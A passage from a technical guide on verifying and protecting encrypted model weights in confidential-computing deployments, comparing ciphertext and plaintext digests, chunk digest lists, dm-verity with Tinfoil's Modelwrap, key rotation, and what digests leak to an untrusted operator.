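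Authentication tags limit the replacement to files that are valid under K1, but those include older releases and models encrypted by a thief, which the company added the ciphertext digest to exclude. A check on the host therefore gives the owner no security beyond the tags, although it helps an honest operator catch a broken download early.

A check inside the TEE leaves the same gap if the loader rereads the file from disk afterward. Tinfoil says it does not rely on a signature check after download because a malicious hypervisor (the host software that runs the virtual machine) can change the disk after the check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar gap between verification on the CPU and use on the GPU, and treats storage systems and model repositories as untrusted.

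As with the tag check, the loader has to use the copy it checked. Li and colleagues' loader reads each model file into memory, checks its digest, and builds the tensors from those same bytes, without opening the file again. It also requires the set of file names to match the approved list exactly, so the operator can't add an extra file.

This is harder with a single digest over a 128 GiB file. The loader learns whether the digest matches only after the last byte, so it would have to keep the whole ciphertext in protected memory until then. A list of chunk digests avoids this. The company calculates the SHA-256 value of each encrypted chunk, including its tag, and writes the values in order:

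32,768 chunks × 32 bytes = 1,048,576 bytes = 1 MiB

The 39-byte header goes at the top of the list, and the policy names the hash of the result instead of the hash of the whole file. Both hashes identify the same bytes.

The loader first copies the list into the TEE's memory and checks it against the policy. It then reads each 4 MiB chunk and its tag into the TEE's memory, hashes them, compares the result with the list entry for that position, and then decrypts that same copy. If the operator swaps two chunks, both comparisons fail. If the operator cuts off the end of the file, the loader finds entries with no matching chunk. Several processes can load different parts at once, each with its own 1 MiB copy of the list.

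A Merkle tree would also work, but the list is simpler at this size. Storing the full 480-byte proof next to every chunk would add 15 MiB to the file.

Operating systems can do the same job with much smaller blocks. Tinfoil uses dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks every disk read against a hash tree and returns an error if a block doesn't match. It uses 4 KiB blocks, so the example model needs about 33.5 million hashes, which take up 1 GiB, plus a little for the upper levels of the tree. This agrees with the storage overhead of about 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. Tinfoil also found that, on fast drives, verification made loading a model that was not yet in the disk cache take about 80% longer. The slowdown ends once the weights reach the GPU. Tinfoil hopes that improvements in Linux 6.19 will make these reads roughly 35% faster.

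Tinfoil's root hash covers the unencrypted image. An owner who wants a ciphertext digest can reverse the layers, so that dm-verity checks the encrypted blocks and the decryption layer reads only blocks that pass the check. Neither arrangement requires changes to the inference software.

A signed list is an alternative to naming the list's hash in the policy. Model-signing tools already work similarly. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a library that hashes model files, whole or in shards, and lists the hashes in a manifest for the publisher to sign. For encrypted weights, the loader would hold the owner's public key and accept any list with a valid signature. The company could then issue new files without editing the policy. However, last year's list would still have a valid signature, so the operator could supply it with last year's file. The policy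 would therefore also need a minimum version number.

If the owner wants proof that the whole file is intact before releasing K1, the loader has to read all 128 GiB before it can decrypt anything. It probably can't keep all of that in memory, but it can read the file twice. On the first pass it checks every chunk and keeps only the 1 MiB list. After receiving K1, it reads each chunk again, checks it against the list again, and decrypts it. This doubles the reading and hashing, and the only benefit is finding a bad file before the key arrives. Many owners could reasonably skip the first pass, because a loader that checks each chunk just before decrypting it will never use a wrong one.

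### How many digests 50 customers need

Each new encryption of the same weights produces a new ciphertext digest. If the company has 50 customers and replaces every data key each quarter, it creates 50 × 4 = 200 ciphertext digests a year for one unchanged model.

A single policy shared by all customers must list 50 digests, and up to 100 during each changeover because sites won't all switch on the same day. If the company removes old digests too soon, some customers' machines will fail to restart. If it forgets to remove them, the loader will keep accepting old files. Separate policies for each customer would be safer, since each would list only one digest, or two during a changeover, and a site could not load another customer's file.

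Fifty copies of the checkpoint take up 6.25 TiB. Encrypting them four times a year produces 25 TiB of ciphertext and requires sending each site 128 GiB every quarter, which most data centers can handle easily. The 200 policy changes are the bigger risk because people have to approve them, and someone could paste the wrong value into any of them.

Putting the ciphertext inside the machine image adds more steps. In Fortanix's *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application*, the model owner encrypts the model, adds it to a container image, and uses that container image to build the confidential virtual machine image that the customer runs. The build also takes an identifier for the customer's group. With quarterly re-encryption, the company would build, register and deliver 200 machine images a year.

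The company can avoid most of this by replacing only the wrapping keys, which leaves C1, the commitment string and H(C1) unchanged. It can also encrypt the weights once for all customers and wrap the same data key separately for each one, which the AWS Encryption SDK supports.

| Arrangement for 50 customers | Digests valid at once, outside changeovers | Digests created per year | Ciphertext produced |
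|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data keys, replaced quarterly | 50 | 200 | 25 TiB a year |
| Separate data keys, only wrapping keys replaced | 50 | 0 after the first 50 | 6.25 TiB once |
| One data key, wrapped for each customer | 1 | 0 after the first | 128 GiB once |

All of these counts start again when the company releases new weights, because it should encrypt each version under a new data key.

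The last arrangement is less secure because a data key that leaks at one site opens the copies at all 50. With separate keys, a thief who has K1 also needs a copy of C1, and the company can tell which site a leaked key came from. The benefit of separate keys is limited, because someone who steals K1 from customer A's site can probably get C1 there too, and both customers' files contain the same weights.

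Replacing the data key after a leak also has limited value. A thief who has both K1 and C1 already has the weights, and encrypting them again under a new key doesn't change that. A new key can help if the thief has only K1 and every copy of C1 is deleted before the thief finds one, but an untrusted operator may keep old files. The other reason to retire K1 is to stop a thief from substituting a malicious model encrypted under it, but a ciphertext digest in the policy already prevents that. A company that names ciphertext digests can therefore reasonably rotate the wrapping keys every quarter and keep each data key until the next model version.

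Re-wrapping leaves the digest unchanged only if the wrapped key is outside the hashed bytes. AWS says that its Encryption SDK stores all the wrapped data keys in the same message as the encrypted data, so adding a customer or changing a wrapping key would change a digest of the whole message. For weights, the company can keep the wrapped keys in a separate small file or in the key service. Using a separate file left the S3 client vulnerable, so the commitment string has to stay in the hashed bytes.

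### What customer A can't find out from H(C1)

Suppose customer A suspects that the company is serving the public base model and charging for a fine-tuned one. Publishers often release digests of their unencrypted files. NVIDIA, for example, signs its published models with a manifest that lists a hash of each file, such as SHA-256. If customer A had a plaintext digest made in the same way, a match with the public list would confirm the suspicion. But H(C1) matches nothing on that list, whichever model is in the file. Customer A also can't calculate the digest of the encrypted public model, because it depends on K1 and the nonce prefix.

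The same problem affects evaluation reports. In *Attestable Audits*, the audit evidence refers to the hash of the decrypted model, so a customer with only H(C1) can't look up the result. An evaluator could include H(C1) in the report instead, which would work for customer A until the company re-encrypted the weights. Customer B, who has H(C2), would need a second evaluation or the company's assurance that both ciphertexts contain the same weights.

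Customer A also cannot easily tell whether a change in H(C1) comes from a new data key or a different model. With quarterly re-encryption, the digest changes four times a year, and each time customer A has to ask the company which it was.

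## Naming the plaintext digest in a policy

If a policy names the plaintext digest H(W), customer A doesn't have to ask the company why the digest changed, because it changes only when the weights file does.

H(W) also works without the fixed encryption settings and key commitment that H(C1) needs. A loader that checks H(W) hashes the decrypted weights, so the key and nonces don't matter. If a thief encrypts a backdoored model under K1, the authentication tags will be valid but the digest won't match H(W). The company with 50 customers approves one digest per model release instead of 200 digests a year.

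The drawback is timing. The loader can calculate H(W) only after it has the key.

### Comparing H(W) with public records

If customer A suspects that the company is serving the public base model, A can download that model, calculate its digest by the method the policy names, and compare the result with H(W). A match would confirm the suspicion, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence against it, because the company could change H(W) by flipping the last bit of a single weight, with no noticeable effect on the answers.

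Signatures and evaluations are more useful when they refer to H(W). *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) strongly recommends that model producers publish signed claims about a model, so that each claim is tied to its author. A claim that names H(W) applies to every encrypted copy. An evaluator who tested W can put H(W) in the report, and both customers can rely on that report no matter how many times the keys change.

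### Which bytes the digest covers

Quantizing or repacking a checkpoint changes its digest. An 8-bit version would be about 64 GiB, and neither the digest nor the evaluation of the 16-bit file applies to it. An owner who allows both versions has to list both digests in the policy.

A policy therefore has to state what the digest covers. There are several reasonable choices, and each has different side effects.

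| What the owner hashes | What changes the digest besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Each published file | File format, and how the model is split into files |
| A disk image that holds the model's files | The above, plus the file layout and the version of the filesystem tool |
| The tensors, in a fixed order | Only their names, shapes and number types |

Hashing only the tensors exposes the loader's parser to unchecked data, because the loader must parse the file to find the tensors. Tinfoil's packaging tool, Modelwrap, hashes a disk image instead. According to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the resulting root hash depends on the model's exact Hugging Face revision and on a numbered "pack schema", which fixes the file layout and the filesystem tooling. Anyone can rebuild a public model's image from those two inputs and compare the root hashes.

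Version 0.2.1 of Tinfoil's tool, from July 2026, mixes a salt into every hash, and it calculates the salt from the model's name and revision. If the owner of a private model packs a local folder without giving a name, the tool uses the folder's name. Packing identical weights from folders called "customer-a" and "customer-b" then produces two different roots, so the customers can't tell from the roots that they share a model. The owner can avoid this by giving the model the same name both times.

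The digest also covers only the stored file. Inference servers such as vLLM can quantize weights while loading them, so customer A could get a lower-precision model from a file with the right digest. The policy must therefore also specify the server's settings. Tinfoil's *Configuration reference* describes a measured file that names the model and includes the server's command-line arguments, so a customer can check both.

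### Refusing a model after the key has arrived

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a flow in which the virtual machine receives the model key once attestation passes, so the loader already holds K1 by the time it detects a wrong H(W).

If the loader works properly, the owner loses only some time. K1 is in the TEE's memory, where the operator can't read it, and the loader can erase it and exit. But the refusal depends entirely on the loader's code, and nothing outside the TEE can intervene if the loader continues.

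The owner can rely on that code because it is measured. In NVIDIA's design, the measurement covers the whole boot chain, the inference server and any configuration that affects policy, so changing any of them also changes which keys the virtual machine can get. If an operator deletes the digest check, the measurement changes and the virtual machine doesn't get the key.

The check can still fail in ways that leave the measurement looking correct:

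- The loader takes the expected digest from an environment variable or a file that the operator controls. The operator then supplies the digest of another model.
- The loader logs a warning on a mismatch and keeps going.
- The approved image has a debug option that skips the check, and the operator can turn it on at launch.
- The approved code has a bug. Attestation shows that the loader is the approved one and can't show that the approved one is correct.

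Tinfoil's handling of debug mode closes one of these gaps. *Private secrets* explains that an enclave in debug mode ignores the address of the owner's key server, and that the key server would in any case refuse its attestation.

### Why one hash over the whole file comes too late

A loader usually streams a large model in 4 MiB chunks. It checks each chunk's tag, decrypts the chunk, adds the plaintext to a running SHA-256 calculation and copies it to the GPU. The loader can check whether H(W) matches only after it has copied all 32,768 chunks to the GPU.

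Because of the authentication tags, the only wrong weights that could load are an old release or a thief's model encrypted under K1. Wrong weights in GPU memory do no harm until a prompt arrives, so the loader can wait to serve prompts until it finishes hashing the weights, and clear the GPU if the digest doesn't match.

The file parser is the bigger worry because it runs before the digest is known, on a file that the thief may have written. A safetensors file contains only a header and numbers, so the thief would have to exploit a bug in the parser. PyTorch's older checkpoint format uses Python's pickle, and loading a pickle can run arbitrary code. PyTorch has restricted this by default since version 2.6, but a loader that uses an older version or turns the restriction off could run the thief's program inside the TEE. That program could disable the digest check and read customer A's prompts.

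The loader could avoid early use by keeping the whole plaintext in the CPU's protected memory until the hash finishes. This needs another 128 GiB of memory for the example checkpoint, and it is slow because SHA-256 over one long input can't be divided among cores.

### Checking each chunk before use

The list of chunk digests from the ciphertext policy also solves this if the company hashes the plaintext chunks instead of the encrypted ones. The loader decrypts each chunk, hashes it, and passes it to the parser or the GPU only if the result matches the list entry for that position. On a mismatch, the loader erases the key and exits. The company also has to encrypt the list, because an operator could otherwise compare individual chunks with the public model.

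Each process that loads the model holds at most 4 MiB of unchecked plaintext, so 16 processes hold at most 64 MiB. The loader checks the safetensors header along with the first chunk, so the parser never reads a header the company didn't write. If the operator substitutes last month's checkpoint, the loader stops at the first chunk that differs, probably one of the first few, because fine-tuning changes most weights.

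The hash of the list differs from the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, which is the value publishers usually post. Anyone can download a public model and calculate both, but only the company and those it trusts with the weights can do this for a private model. Customers of a private model therefore have to trust the company or an auditor that both values come from the same file.

### How Modelwrap does it

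Tinfoil released Modelwrap in February 2026 and updated its description in June. The tool downloads a model at a fixed revision, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums, and arranges them in a standard layout. It then writes them to a disk image in EROFS, a read-only Linux filesystem. Finally, it builds a dm-verity hash tree over the image, with 128 hashes in each 4 KiB tree block.

For the example's 33,554,432 blocks, the tree has four levels:

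262,144 + 2,048 + 16 + 1 = 264,209 hash blocks, or about 1.01 GiB

The storage overhead of about 0.8% barely depends on the model's size, because each hash block covers 128 data blocks and 1/128 is 0.78%.

The next step is to include the root hash in the attestation. In its blog post, Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line, the list of settings passed to Linux at startup. The hardware measures this command line. In Tinfoil's architecture documentation, the command line instead contains the SHA-256 hash of a configuration file, which specifies the root hash. In both cases, specifying a different model changes the measurement.

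Two dm-verity settings can weaken its check on disk reads, so the measured configuration has to control them. One is `check_at_most_once`, which verifies a block only the first time the machine reads it from disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this option catches changes made while the disk is offline but misses changes made while the system is running. An operator who controls the disk could supply the correct block on the first read and an altered one later, after Linux had dropped its copy from memory. Tinfoil checks every read.

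A dm-verity image normally starts its hash tree with a header that records the block sizes, the salt and the amount of data. The kernel doesn't read this header. Its documentation relies on other software to verify the header, or on the system's builder to pass the same parameters on a verified command line. Recent versions of Modelwrap ignore the header and take the data size from the measured model reference. Hash blocks and data blocks are both 4 KiB, and dm-verity hashes them in the same way, so an operator who could choose the data size, and with it the depth of the tree, could pass off a block of hashes as a block of weights.

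Tinfoil timed the packaging step for three public models.

| Model | Size | Build time | Speed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 0.1 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

At the speed of the two large models, processing the example checkpoint would take a little over three minutes, mostly to write the image and compute hashes. The company does this once per release.

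Loading takes more time in total because every restart repeats it. On a drive that reads 7 GB per second, the 80% slowdown Tinfoil measured would lengthen the example's load from 20 seconds to about 35. Tinfoil calls its measurement the worst case because none of the model was already in the machine's memory.

### Hash check above or below decryption

For private weights, Tinfoil suggests encrypting the disk with dm-crypt, the Linux layer that encrypts and decrypts disk blocks, and giving the key only to the attested enclave. This adds a second layer between the inference server and the disk, and the order of the two layers determines what the root hash covers.

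| Order of a read, from the disk upward | What the root hash covers | Effect of a new data key |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, decryption, hash check | The decrypted weights | The root stays the same |
| Disk, hash check, decryption | The encrypted blocks | The root changes |

The machine rejects an altered block before decrypting it if the hash check sits below decryption. If the check sits above, dm-verity rejects the block after decryption but before it reaches the filesystem.

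Modelwrap checks the data after decrypting it. Version 0.2.0, from June 2026, already had the encrypted format. The packer builds the image and its hash tree, then encrypts them together, and the verification command decrypts them before checking the tree. The root is therefore a plaintext digest, and it is public because Tinfoil requires the configuration file that names it to be in a public repository.

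The cipher is AES-XTS, which has no authentication tags, but the hash tree above it catches a scrambled block because it no longer matches its hash. Together they protect against the operator about as well as AES-GCM does, and they also stop a thief who has the key from altering the weights undetected.

Tinfoil ties the disk key to the digest as well. The owner holds a 64-byte master key, and the tool derives the actual disk key from it with HKDF, a standard key derivation function, using the root hash and an identifier made from the model's name as the salt. This has some useful consequences for the example:

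- A new version of the weights has a new root and so gets a new disk key, even if the company keeps its master key. An operator who saved both versions can't compare their ciphertext to see which blocks stayed the same.
- If the company gives customers A and B different master keys, they receive different encrypted images with the same root.
- If the company packs the same weights under the same name and master key, it gets the same disk key and the same ciphertext. To rotate the data key it has to change the master key.
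- Asking for the wrong root produces the wrong disk key, so the image decrypts to noise and fails to mount.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs ordinary containers inside TEEs, doesn't settle on hashing before or after encryption for its encrypted volumes. Its guest software, the Confidential Data Hub, unlocks volumes inside the TEE. The Hub's *Secure mount with Block Device* describes two kinds of volume, one based on LUKS2 (the standard Linux format for encrypted disks, which uses dm-crypt) and the other on the ZFS filesystem's own encryption. Neither has a setting for a root hash, so the setup amounts to a key-only policy, in which any volume that opens under the key will mount.

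LUKS2 volumes can also use dm-integrity, which stores a tag for each disk sector. LUKS2's authenticated mode calculates the tags over the encrypted sectors, so the check happens before decryption. According to Arch Linux's *integritysetup(8)*, the main advantage over dm-verity is that dm-integrity allows writing as well as reading. But the tags don't combine into one value that a policy could name, and an old sector still passes the check if its old tag is restored with it. The option is off by default, and the guide warns of a loss of more than 30% in disk performance.

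This design suits temporary files better than weights. In *Trust No One*, a 2025 talk on storage for Confidential Containers, Bombo described volumes that combine dm-crypt and dm-integrity for short-lived data too large for memory, but left the design for persistent storage open. A 2026 FOSDEM talk recommended dm-verity for the read-only parts of a confidential machine, and encryption with integrity protection for the parts it writes to. Model weights don't change while the server runs, so they belong in the read-only group.

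Many tools still default to plain disk encryption. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) lists attacks that a host with write access to the storage can attempt against this setup. An owner who uses Confidential Containers can put a dm-verity image inside the encrypted volume and name its root hash in measured configuration, which gives the same order of hashing and encryption as Modelwrap.

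### How much loading time the hash adds

The example checkpoint is 137.4 GB in decimal units. The estimates below assume that one server core with AES and SHA instructions runs AES decryption and GCM's tag calculation at 10 GB per second each, and SHA-256 at 2 GB per second. These are round numbers, and real processors vary by a factor of two or more. An owner can replace them with results from OpenSSL's built-in speed test.

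| Step | Time on one core | Time on eight cores |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt with AES | 14 s | 1.7 s |
| Check the GCM tags | 14 s | 1.7 s |
| Hash the plaintext chunks with SHA-256 | 69 s | 8.6 s |
| Also hash the ciphertext chunks | 69 s | 8.6 s |

The tags take little processor time. Adding a plaintext hash raises the total from 27 to 96 seconds of processor time, and nearly all of the increase comes from SHA-256.

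Whether hashing slows the load depends on the drive and the number of cores. At 7 GB per second, reading the file takes 20 seconds. Eight cores can decrypt, check tags and hash the plaintext in 12 seconds, so if they work while the drive reads, the hash adds almost nothing to the load time. Hashing the ciphertext as well brings the processing time to 21 seconds, about the same as the reading time. With only two cores, the plaintext policy takes 48 seconds, more than twice the reading time.

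These figures assume that the loader hashes chunks in parallel. With a single hash over the whole file, loading would take 69 seconds even with 64 cores. For systems that use dm-verity, Tinfoil's 80% figure is a better guide than the table, because the kernel handles millions of small blocks and may not spread the hashing evenly across cores.

Dropping the GCM tags would save 14 of the 96 seconds, and the plaintext hashes would still catch every alteration. But the loader would decrypt altered chunks before detecting the change, and a damaged file would give the same error as a different model encrypted under the right key. With the tags, a damaged chunk fails the tag check, while a different model passes it and then fails the hash.

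## What each digest tells an untrusted operator

A policy that includes the plaintext digest can reduce the owner's secrecy. Customer A's operator can't read the weights or the prompts, but it can read most of what crosses the TEE boundary, including any digest in a launch setting or an attestation report. A plaintext digest lets anyone with a candidate model check whether that model is the one running, while a ciphertext digest gives the operator no new information.

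### What the operator knows without a digest

The operator stores customer A's file, so it knows the file is 137,439,477,799 bytes long. The chunk layout isn't secret, so the operator can subtract the 39-byte header and the 32,768 tags and find that the checkpoint is exactly 128 GiB. *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2008) warns that an exact size can confirm a guess when few likely files have that size. Few public models are likely to match, and the private checkpoint's base is probably among them, because fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged. For the same reason, size can't show whether the service runs the private checkpoint or the base. The owner can hide the exact size by padding the file before encrypting it.

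The operator also sees when the loader reads the file, when requests arrive and how long the answers take. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a hosting service for confidential inference, lists timing, sizes and "the model being called" as information that its design may still reveal. If the operator can see the model's name, hiding its digest may protect little.

### What the ciphertext digest adds

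The operator can calculate H(C1) from the file on its own disk, so it learns nothing more from the digest. A file that the company encrypted under a random key reveals only its length. The company can therefore put H(C1) in a policy, a log or a public web page without telling the operator anything new.

A ciphertext digest can reveal a little to people who don't have the file. If the company encrypts the checkpoint once and wraps the same data key for 50 customers, all 50 deployments have the same ciphertext digest. Anyone who collects their attestation reports can see which customers share a model and when each one received a new version. An operator that hosts two of these customers can learn the same about them by comparing files. Encrypting the checkpoint with a separate data key for each customer prevents this.

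The operator can also infer that a new ciphertext contains new weights if the owner rotates only its wrapping keys and keeps each data key until the next release. An owner who wants to hide release dates has to re-encrypt the weights on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have changed.

### The plaintext digest as an equality test

H(W) doesn't expose weights that the operator doesn't already have. Even if the operator could predict all but the last bit of each of the example's 69 billion weights, it would have 2^69,000,000,000 candidates to try.

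The digest lets the operator test any complete candidate by hashing it the same way and comparing the results. One core can hash 1,000 candidates of 128 GiB each in about 19 hours. If the policy uses the ordinary SHA-256 of each file, the operator can look up many public models without hashing anything, because model hubs list those values.

The test has several uses:

- The operator can find out that a supposedly proprietary service runs an unmodified public checkpoint. It can also test the usual conversions of public models, such as an 8-bit version from a common tool, if the tool always produces the same bytes.
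- A new H(W) means that the weights file changed, even if the company re-encrypts every month to hide this. If an old digest returns, the operator can infer that the company withdrew a release.
- Anyone who sees the digests of both customers knows that they share a model.
- A thief can prove to a buyer that a stolen copy is genuine, which makes the copy easier to sell.

If the digests don't match, the operator learns only that this exact file isn't the one running. A company can prevent a match by flipping one bit in the file, so the operator learns most about companies that didn't realize the digest was visible.

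### Lists of chunk and tensor digests

A list of 32,768 chunk digests lets the operator test each chunk separately against public models. Suppose the company froze the first three quarters of the model and trained only the rest. If the tensors sit at the same positions in both files, about 24,576 digests match the public base, so the operator learns which base the company used and that only 32 GiB of the file is private. If the company added text to the file header, everything after it shifts and few chunks match. Digests of individual tensors still match after such a shift, and a list that also gives names and shapes reveals the architecture.

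Separate digests also reduce the computation needed to guess a model's weights. Some developers produce a model by averaging the weights of two others. Given 1,000 public variants of one base model, there are 499,500 pairs, and mixing proportions in steps of 1% give about 49 million possible merges. Testing all of them against one digest of the whole file would take about 108 years on one core. With a list of chunk digests, the operator can test one 4 MiB chunk of each merge, which takes 29 hours of hashing. The operator would still have to reproduce the company's rounding exactly.

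Small tensors are the worst case. Some models store a single scaling factor as its own tensor. If it is a 16-bit number, it has 65,536 possible values, and the operator can find the right one from its digest in a fraction of a second.

The company therefore has to encrypt its list of plaintext chunk digests, but a list of ciphertext chunk digests can stay public.

### Encryption keys derived from the content

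Cloud storage companies met the equality test long before confidential inference. They want to store one copy of a file that many users upload, which ordinary encryption prevents because each user's ciphertext looks different. Convergent encryption solves this by deriving the key from the file M:

K = H(M), C = E(K, M), T = H(C)

E is a deterministic encryption method, and the server uses the tag T to find duplicates. Two users with the same file produce the same ciphertext, and both can decrypt it. Wilcox-O'Hearn traces the idea to a 1996 mailing-list post by John Pettitt.

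Anyone who already has a file can encrypt it in this way and check whether the result is on the server. Wilcox-O'Hearn calls this the confirmation-of-a-file attack. Developers knew about it and thought it threatened people who stored banned books or pirated films, but not people with private documents. Wilcox-O'Hearn had planned to tell users of Tahoe-LAFS, an encrypted storage system, that nobody could learn anything about their personal files.

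On March 16, 2008, Drew Perttula and Brian Warner found an attack that disproved this assurance. A bank letter may contain pages of standard text and one account number. An attacker who knows the standard text can fill in each possible account number, encrypt the result and compare it with the stored ciphertext. Wilcox-O'Hearn calls this the learn-the-remaining-information attack. An attacker who can perform 2^64 computations can learn at most 64 bits, and the attack fails if the file is more unpredictable than that to the attacker. Software can't tell whether a file is unpredictable enough by inspecting it, because that depends on what the attacker knows.

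The same attack works on a plaintext digest whenever a model's package is mostly public. Suppose a company puts an unmodified public model and a small private configuration file into one disk image, and publishes the root of its dm-verity tree. The configuration contains a password of eight lowercase letters and digits, and the operator can predict everything else. To test a guess, the operator hashes only the 4 KiB block that holds the password and the four tree blocks above it, which takes about 10 microseconds. Testing all 36^8 passwords would take 334 days on one core, or 8 hours on 1,000 cores. This works for an image of any size, because the operator calculates the rest of the tree only once.

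Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart (2013), in *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication*, put these limits in precise terms. Message-locked encryption is their name for any scheme that derives the key from the message. If the message comes from a set of s possibilities, an attacker with the ciphertext can recover it in about s trials, so no such scheme can protect predictable messages. The right measure is min-entropy, which depends only on the attacker's best guess:

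min-entropy = −log2(probability of the likeliest message)

If the operator thinks there is an even chance that a service runs one particular public model, the weights have at most 1 bit of min-entropy, even though the file is 128 GiB. For messages with high min-entropy, convergent ciphertext provably looks like random data if the hash function behaves ideally. A properly fine-tuned model should have high min-entropy.

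They also examined a variant used in Tahoe-LAFS that stores H(K) next to the ciphertext, so the server doesn't have to hash a long file to get its tag. Since K is H(M), this value is the plaintext digest hashed once more, and it works just as well for testing guesses. The variant also allowed a forgery, in which a malicious user uploads one file's ciphertext with a second file's tag. The server then discards an honest user's copy of the second file as a duplicate.

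The company in the example has no reason to use convergent encryption, because it can save the same storage by encrypting once under a random key and wrapping that key for each customer. If it does want to derive keys from content, Warner and Perttula's remedy is to mix in a secret, K = H(secret, M). Only people who know the secret can then run either attack. Modelwrap's disk key has the same form, since it depends on a master key and the root hash.

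### Where the plaintext digest becomes visible

An owner can keep H(W) off its website and still disclose it in the normal course of a deployment.

| Where the digest appears | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Kernel command line, or configuration passed in at launch | The operator, before the machine starts |
| Host-supplied fields in the attestation report | The operator who fills them in, and everyone who receives the report |
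| Report fields that the loader fills in | Everyone who receives the report, and often the operator |
| Key service logs | The service's administrators, including the cloud provider if it runs the service |
| Public transparency log | Everyone, permanently |
| Error messages on the machine's console | The operator |

The operator starts the virtual machine, so it handles the launch settings. AMD's attestation report has a 32-byte field, HOST_DATA, and Intel's has a 48-byte field, MRCONFIGID, for values the host supplies at launch. Designers use these fields to tie a configuration file to the report, and the operator usually has that file too.

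Hardware signs attestation reports to prevent forgery, but the signature doesn't hide their contents. On Intel TDX, the TEE passes its report through the host to the component that signs it, so the operator can read the report even if the customer's connection is encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes results that contain the launch measurement, the runtime registers and, on Intel machines, the name and hash of the policy. Every answer the service returns comes with an attestation certificate.

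Hashing the digest again doesn't hide it. Intel's runtime registers, for example, update by the rule

new value = SHA-384(old value, digest)

An operator who knows the register's old value can compute what the new value would be with a candidate model's digest and check whether it matches the register. The same test works on a measured configuration file if H(W) is the only part the operator doesn't know. Any fixed public calculation still allows this test unless it also includes a secret.

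If an owner attaches H(W) to the wrapped data key as associated data, Amazon's key service writes H(W) unencrypted to its audit log. If the operator runs its machines on Amazon's cloud, its staff may be able to read the log.

Mistakes in transparency logs are the hardest to correct, because nobody can delete an entry. Cohere publishes its AMD attestation policies as signed releases, with signatures that link them to Rekor, a public log of software signatures. This suits a policy that lists open-source software, but if a policy for a private model includes H(W), anyone can test candidate weights against it years later.

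### Encrypted container images

Red Hat and Tinfoil have proposed shipping private weights as encrypted container images, which have an easily missed leak in their configuration. A container image consists of layers, which are archives of files, plus a manifest and a configuration. The manifest lists the digest of each layer as stored. The configuration lists the `diff_ids`, which are digests of each layer's uncompressed archive, as *Understanding container images* (2022) explains. iximiuz Labs' *container image from scratch* shows that this list is one of only three required fields in the configuration.

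Encryption covers the layers but leaves the configuration, which lists the `diff_ids`, readable. Container software compares each unpacked layer with its `diff_id`, so the `diff_ids` must still describe the unencrypted layers. An encrypted image of a private model will therefore normally expose a plaintext digest. The documentation for nerdctl, a command-line tool for containers, describes an `image inspect` command that displays the unencrypted information in an encrypted image. An owner can run it on the encrypted image and compare the `diff_ids` with those of the original.

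A `diff_id` covers the whole archive, including file names, permissions and modification times, so an operator testing for a public model has to reproduce those details too. This gives the owner some accidental protection. A modification time recorded to the nearest second has about 31.5 million possible values in a year, and each guess means hashing the whole file again because the header containing the time comes before the weights. But the configuration that lists the `diff_id` also records when each build step ran, and often the command. If a step downloaded the model during the build, its command may include the model's name, and its timestamp leaves only a few seconds to try.

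Encrypted layers also reveal some information. In *Encrypted container images for container image security at rest*, Berger and Lum encrypt a small public image with three layers. All three digests change, but the sizes stay at 2,789,669, 3,174,665 and 340 bytes, which would probably be enough to identify the image. Their tool can also list the key identifiers of people who can decrypt a layer, and convert them to email addresses if the user has the matching public keys. An operator may therefore be able to learn who else receives the model.

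ocicrypt, the library that performs the encryption, treats its own plaintext digest more carefully. ocicrypt's *encryption.go* generates a random key for each layer and puts the digest of the unencrypted layer in a "private options" record along with the key. It then wraps this record for each recipient, so the operator can't read it. The public options are only base64-encoded, which anyone can reverse. ocicrypt therefore protects one digest of the layer while the image's configuration publishes another.

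The protected digest isn't evidence of what the layer contains, however, because anyone with the recipient's public key can encrypt a layer and write any digest they like. According to a comment in Debian's *encryption.go*, part of the software that copies images, the library never returns this digest after decryption, and callers shouldn't trust it anyway.

The owner can put a file of 32 random bytes in the same layer as the weights, so that the operator can't reproduce the `diff_id`. This works for a single digest of the whole layer. With a list of chunk digests, only the digest of the chunk containing the random bytes changes, and the operator can still match the others. Keeping the image away from the operator isn't a reliable alternative. According to a Red Hat issue tracker entry on confidential containers, the host's container software may pull an encrypted image even though the software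 in the TEE pulls a separate copy, and there was no way to prevent this.

### Salts and keyed hashes

The random file is a simple version of a salted commitment. In its general form, the owner generates a random 256-bit salt, keeps it secret, and publishes

c = H(salt, M)

The comma means the two values are joined unambiguously, and putting a fixed-length 32-byte salt first is enough to ensure this. For weights, M can be the 32-byte digest H(W) instead of the whole file, so c = H(salt, H(W)). The loader computes H(W) as before and then hashes 64 more bytes.

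An operator with the right model would also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values, to confirm the match against the commitment c. The owner can't later claim that c refers to a different model, because that would need a second salt and digest that hash to c, which is a SHA-256 collision. The owner opens the commitment by giving someone the salt and either H(W) or the weights.

In a mailing-list discussion of the Tahoe-LAFS problem, *convergent encryption reconsidered*, one reply called the attack a standard dictionary attack and suggested looking at how systems had dealt with it for password files. Those systems usually store the salt openly next to the hash, which stops an attacker from using one precomputed table against every user but not from guessing a single password. A public salt would hardly slow someone testing a few thousand public models, so the salt for weights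 has to stay secret. Modelwrap's salt isn't secret, so it doesn't hide a model.

A keyed hash uses one long-lived secret key k instead of a salt for each release. The standard construction is HMAC:

HMAC(k, M) = H(k XOR opad, H(k XOR ipad, M))

Here opad and ipad are fixed public constants, and k is padded with zeros to the hash's block length. The owner stores only one secret, but revealing k to open one value exposes every other value made with it. A fresh salt for each release lets the owner open one commitment without exposing the others. The owner should fix the length of k at 32 bytes, because HMAC treats some keys of different lengths as the same key.

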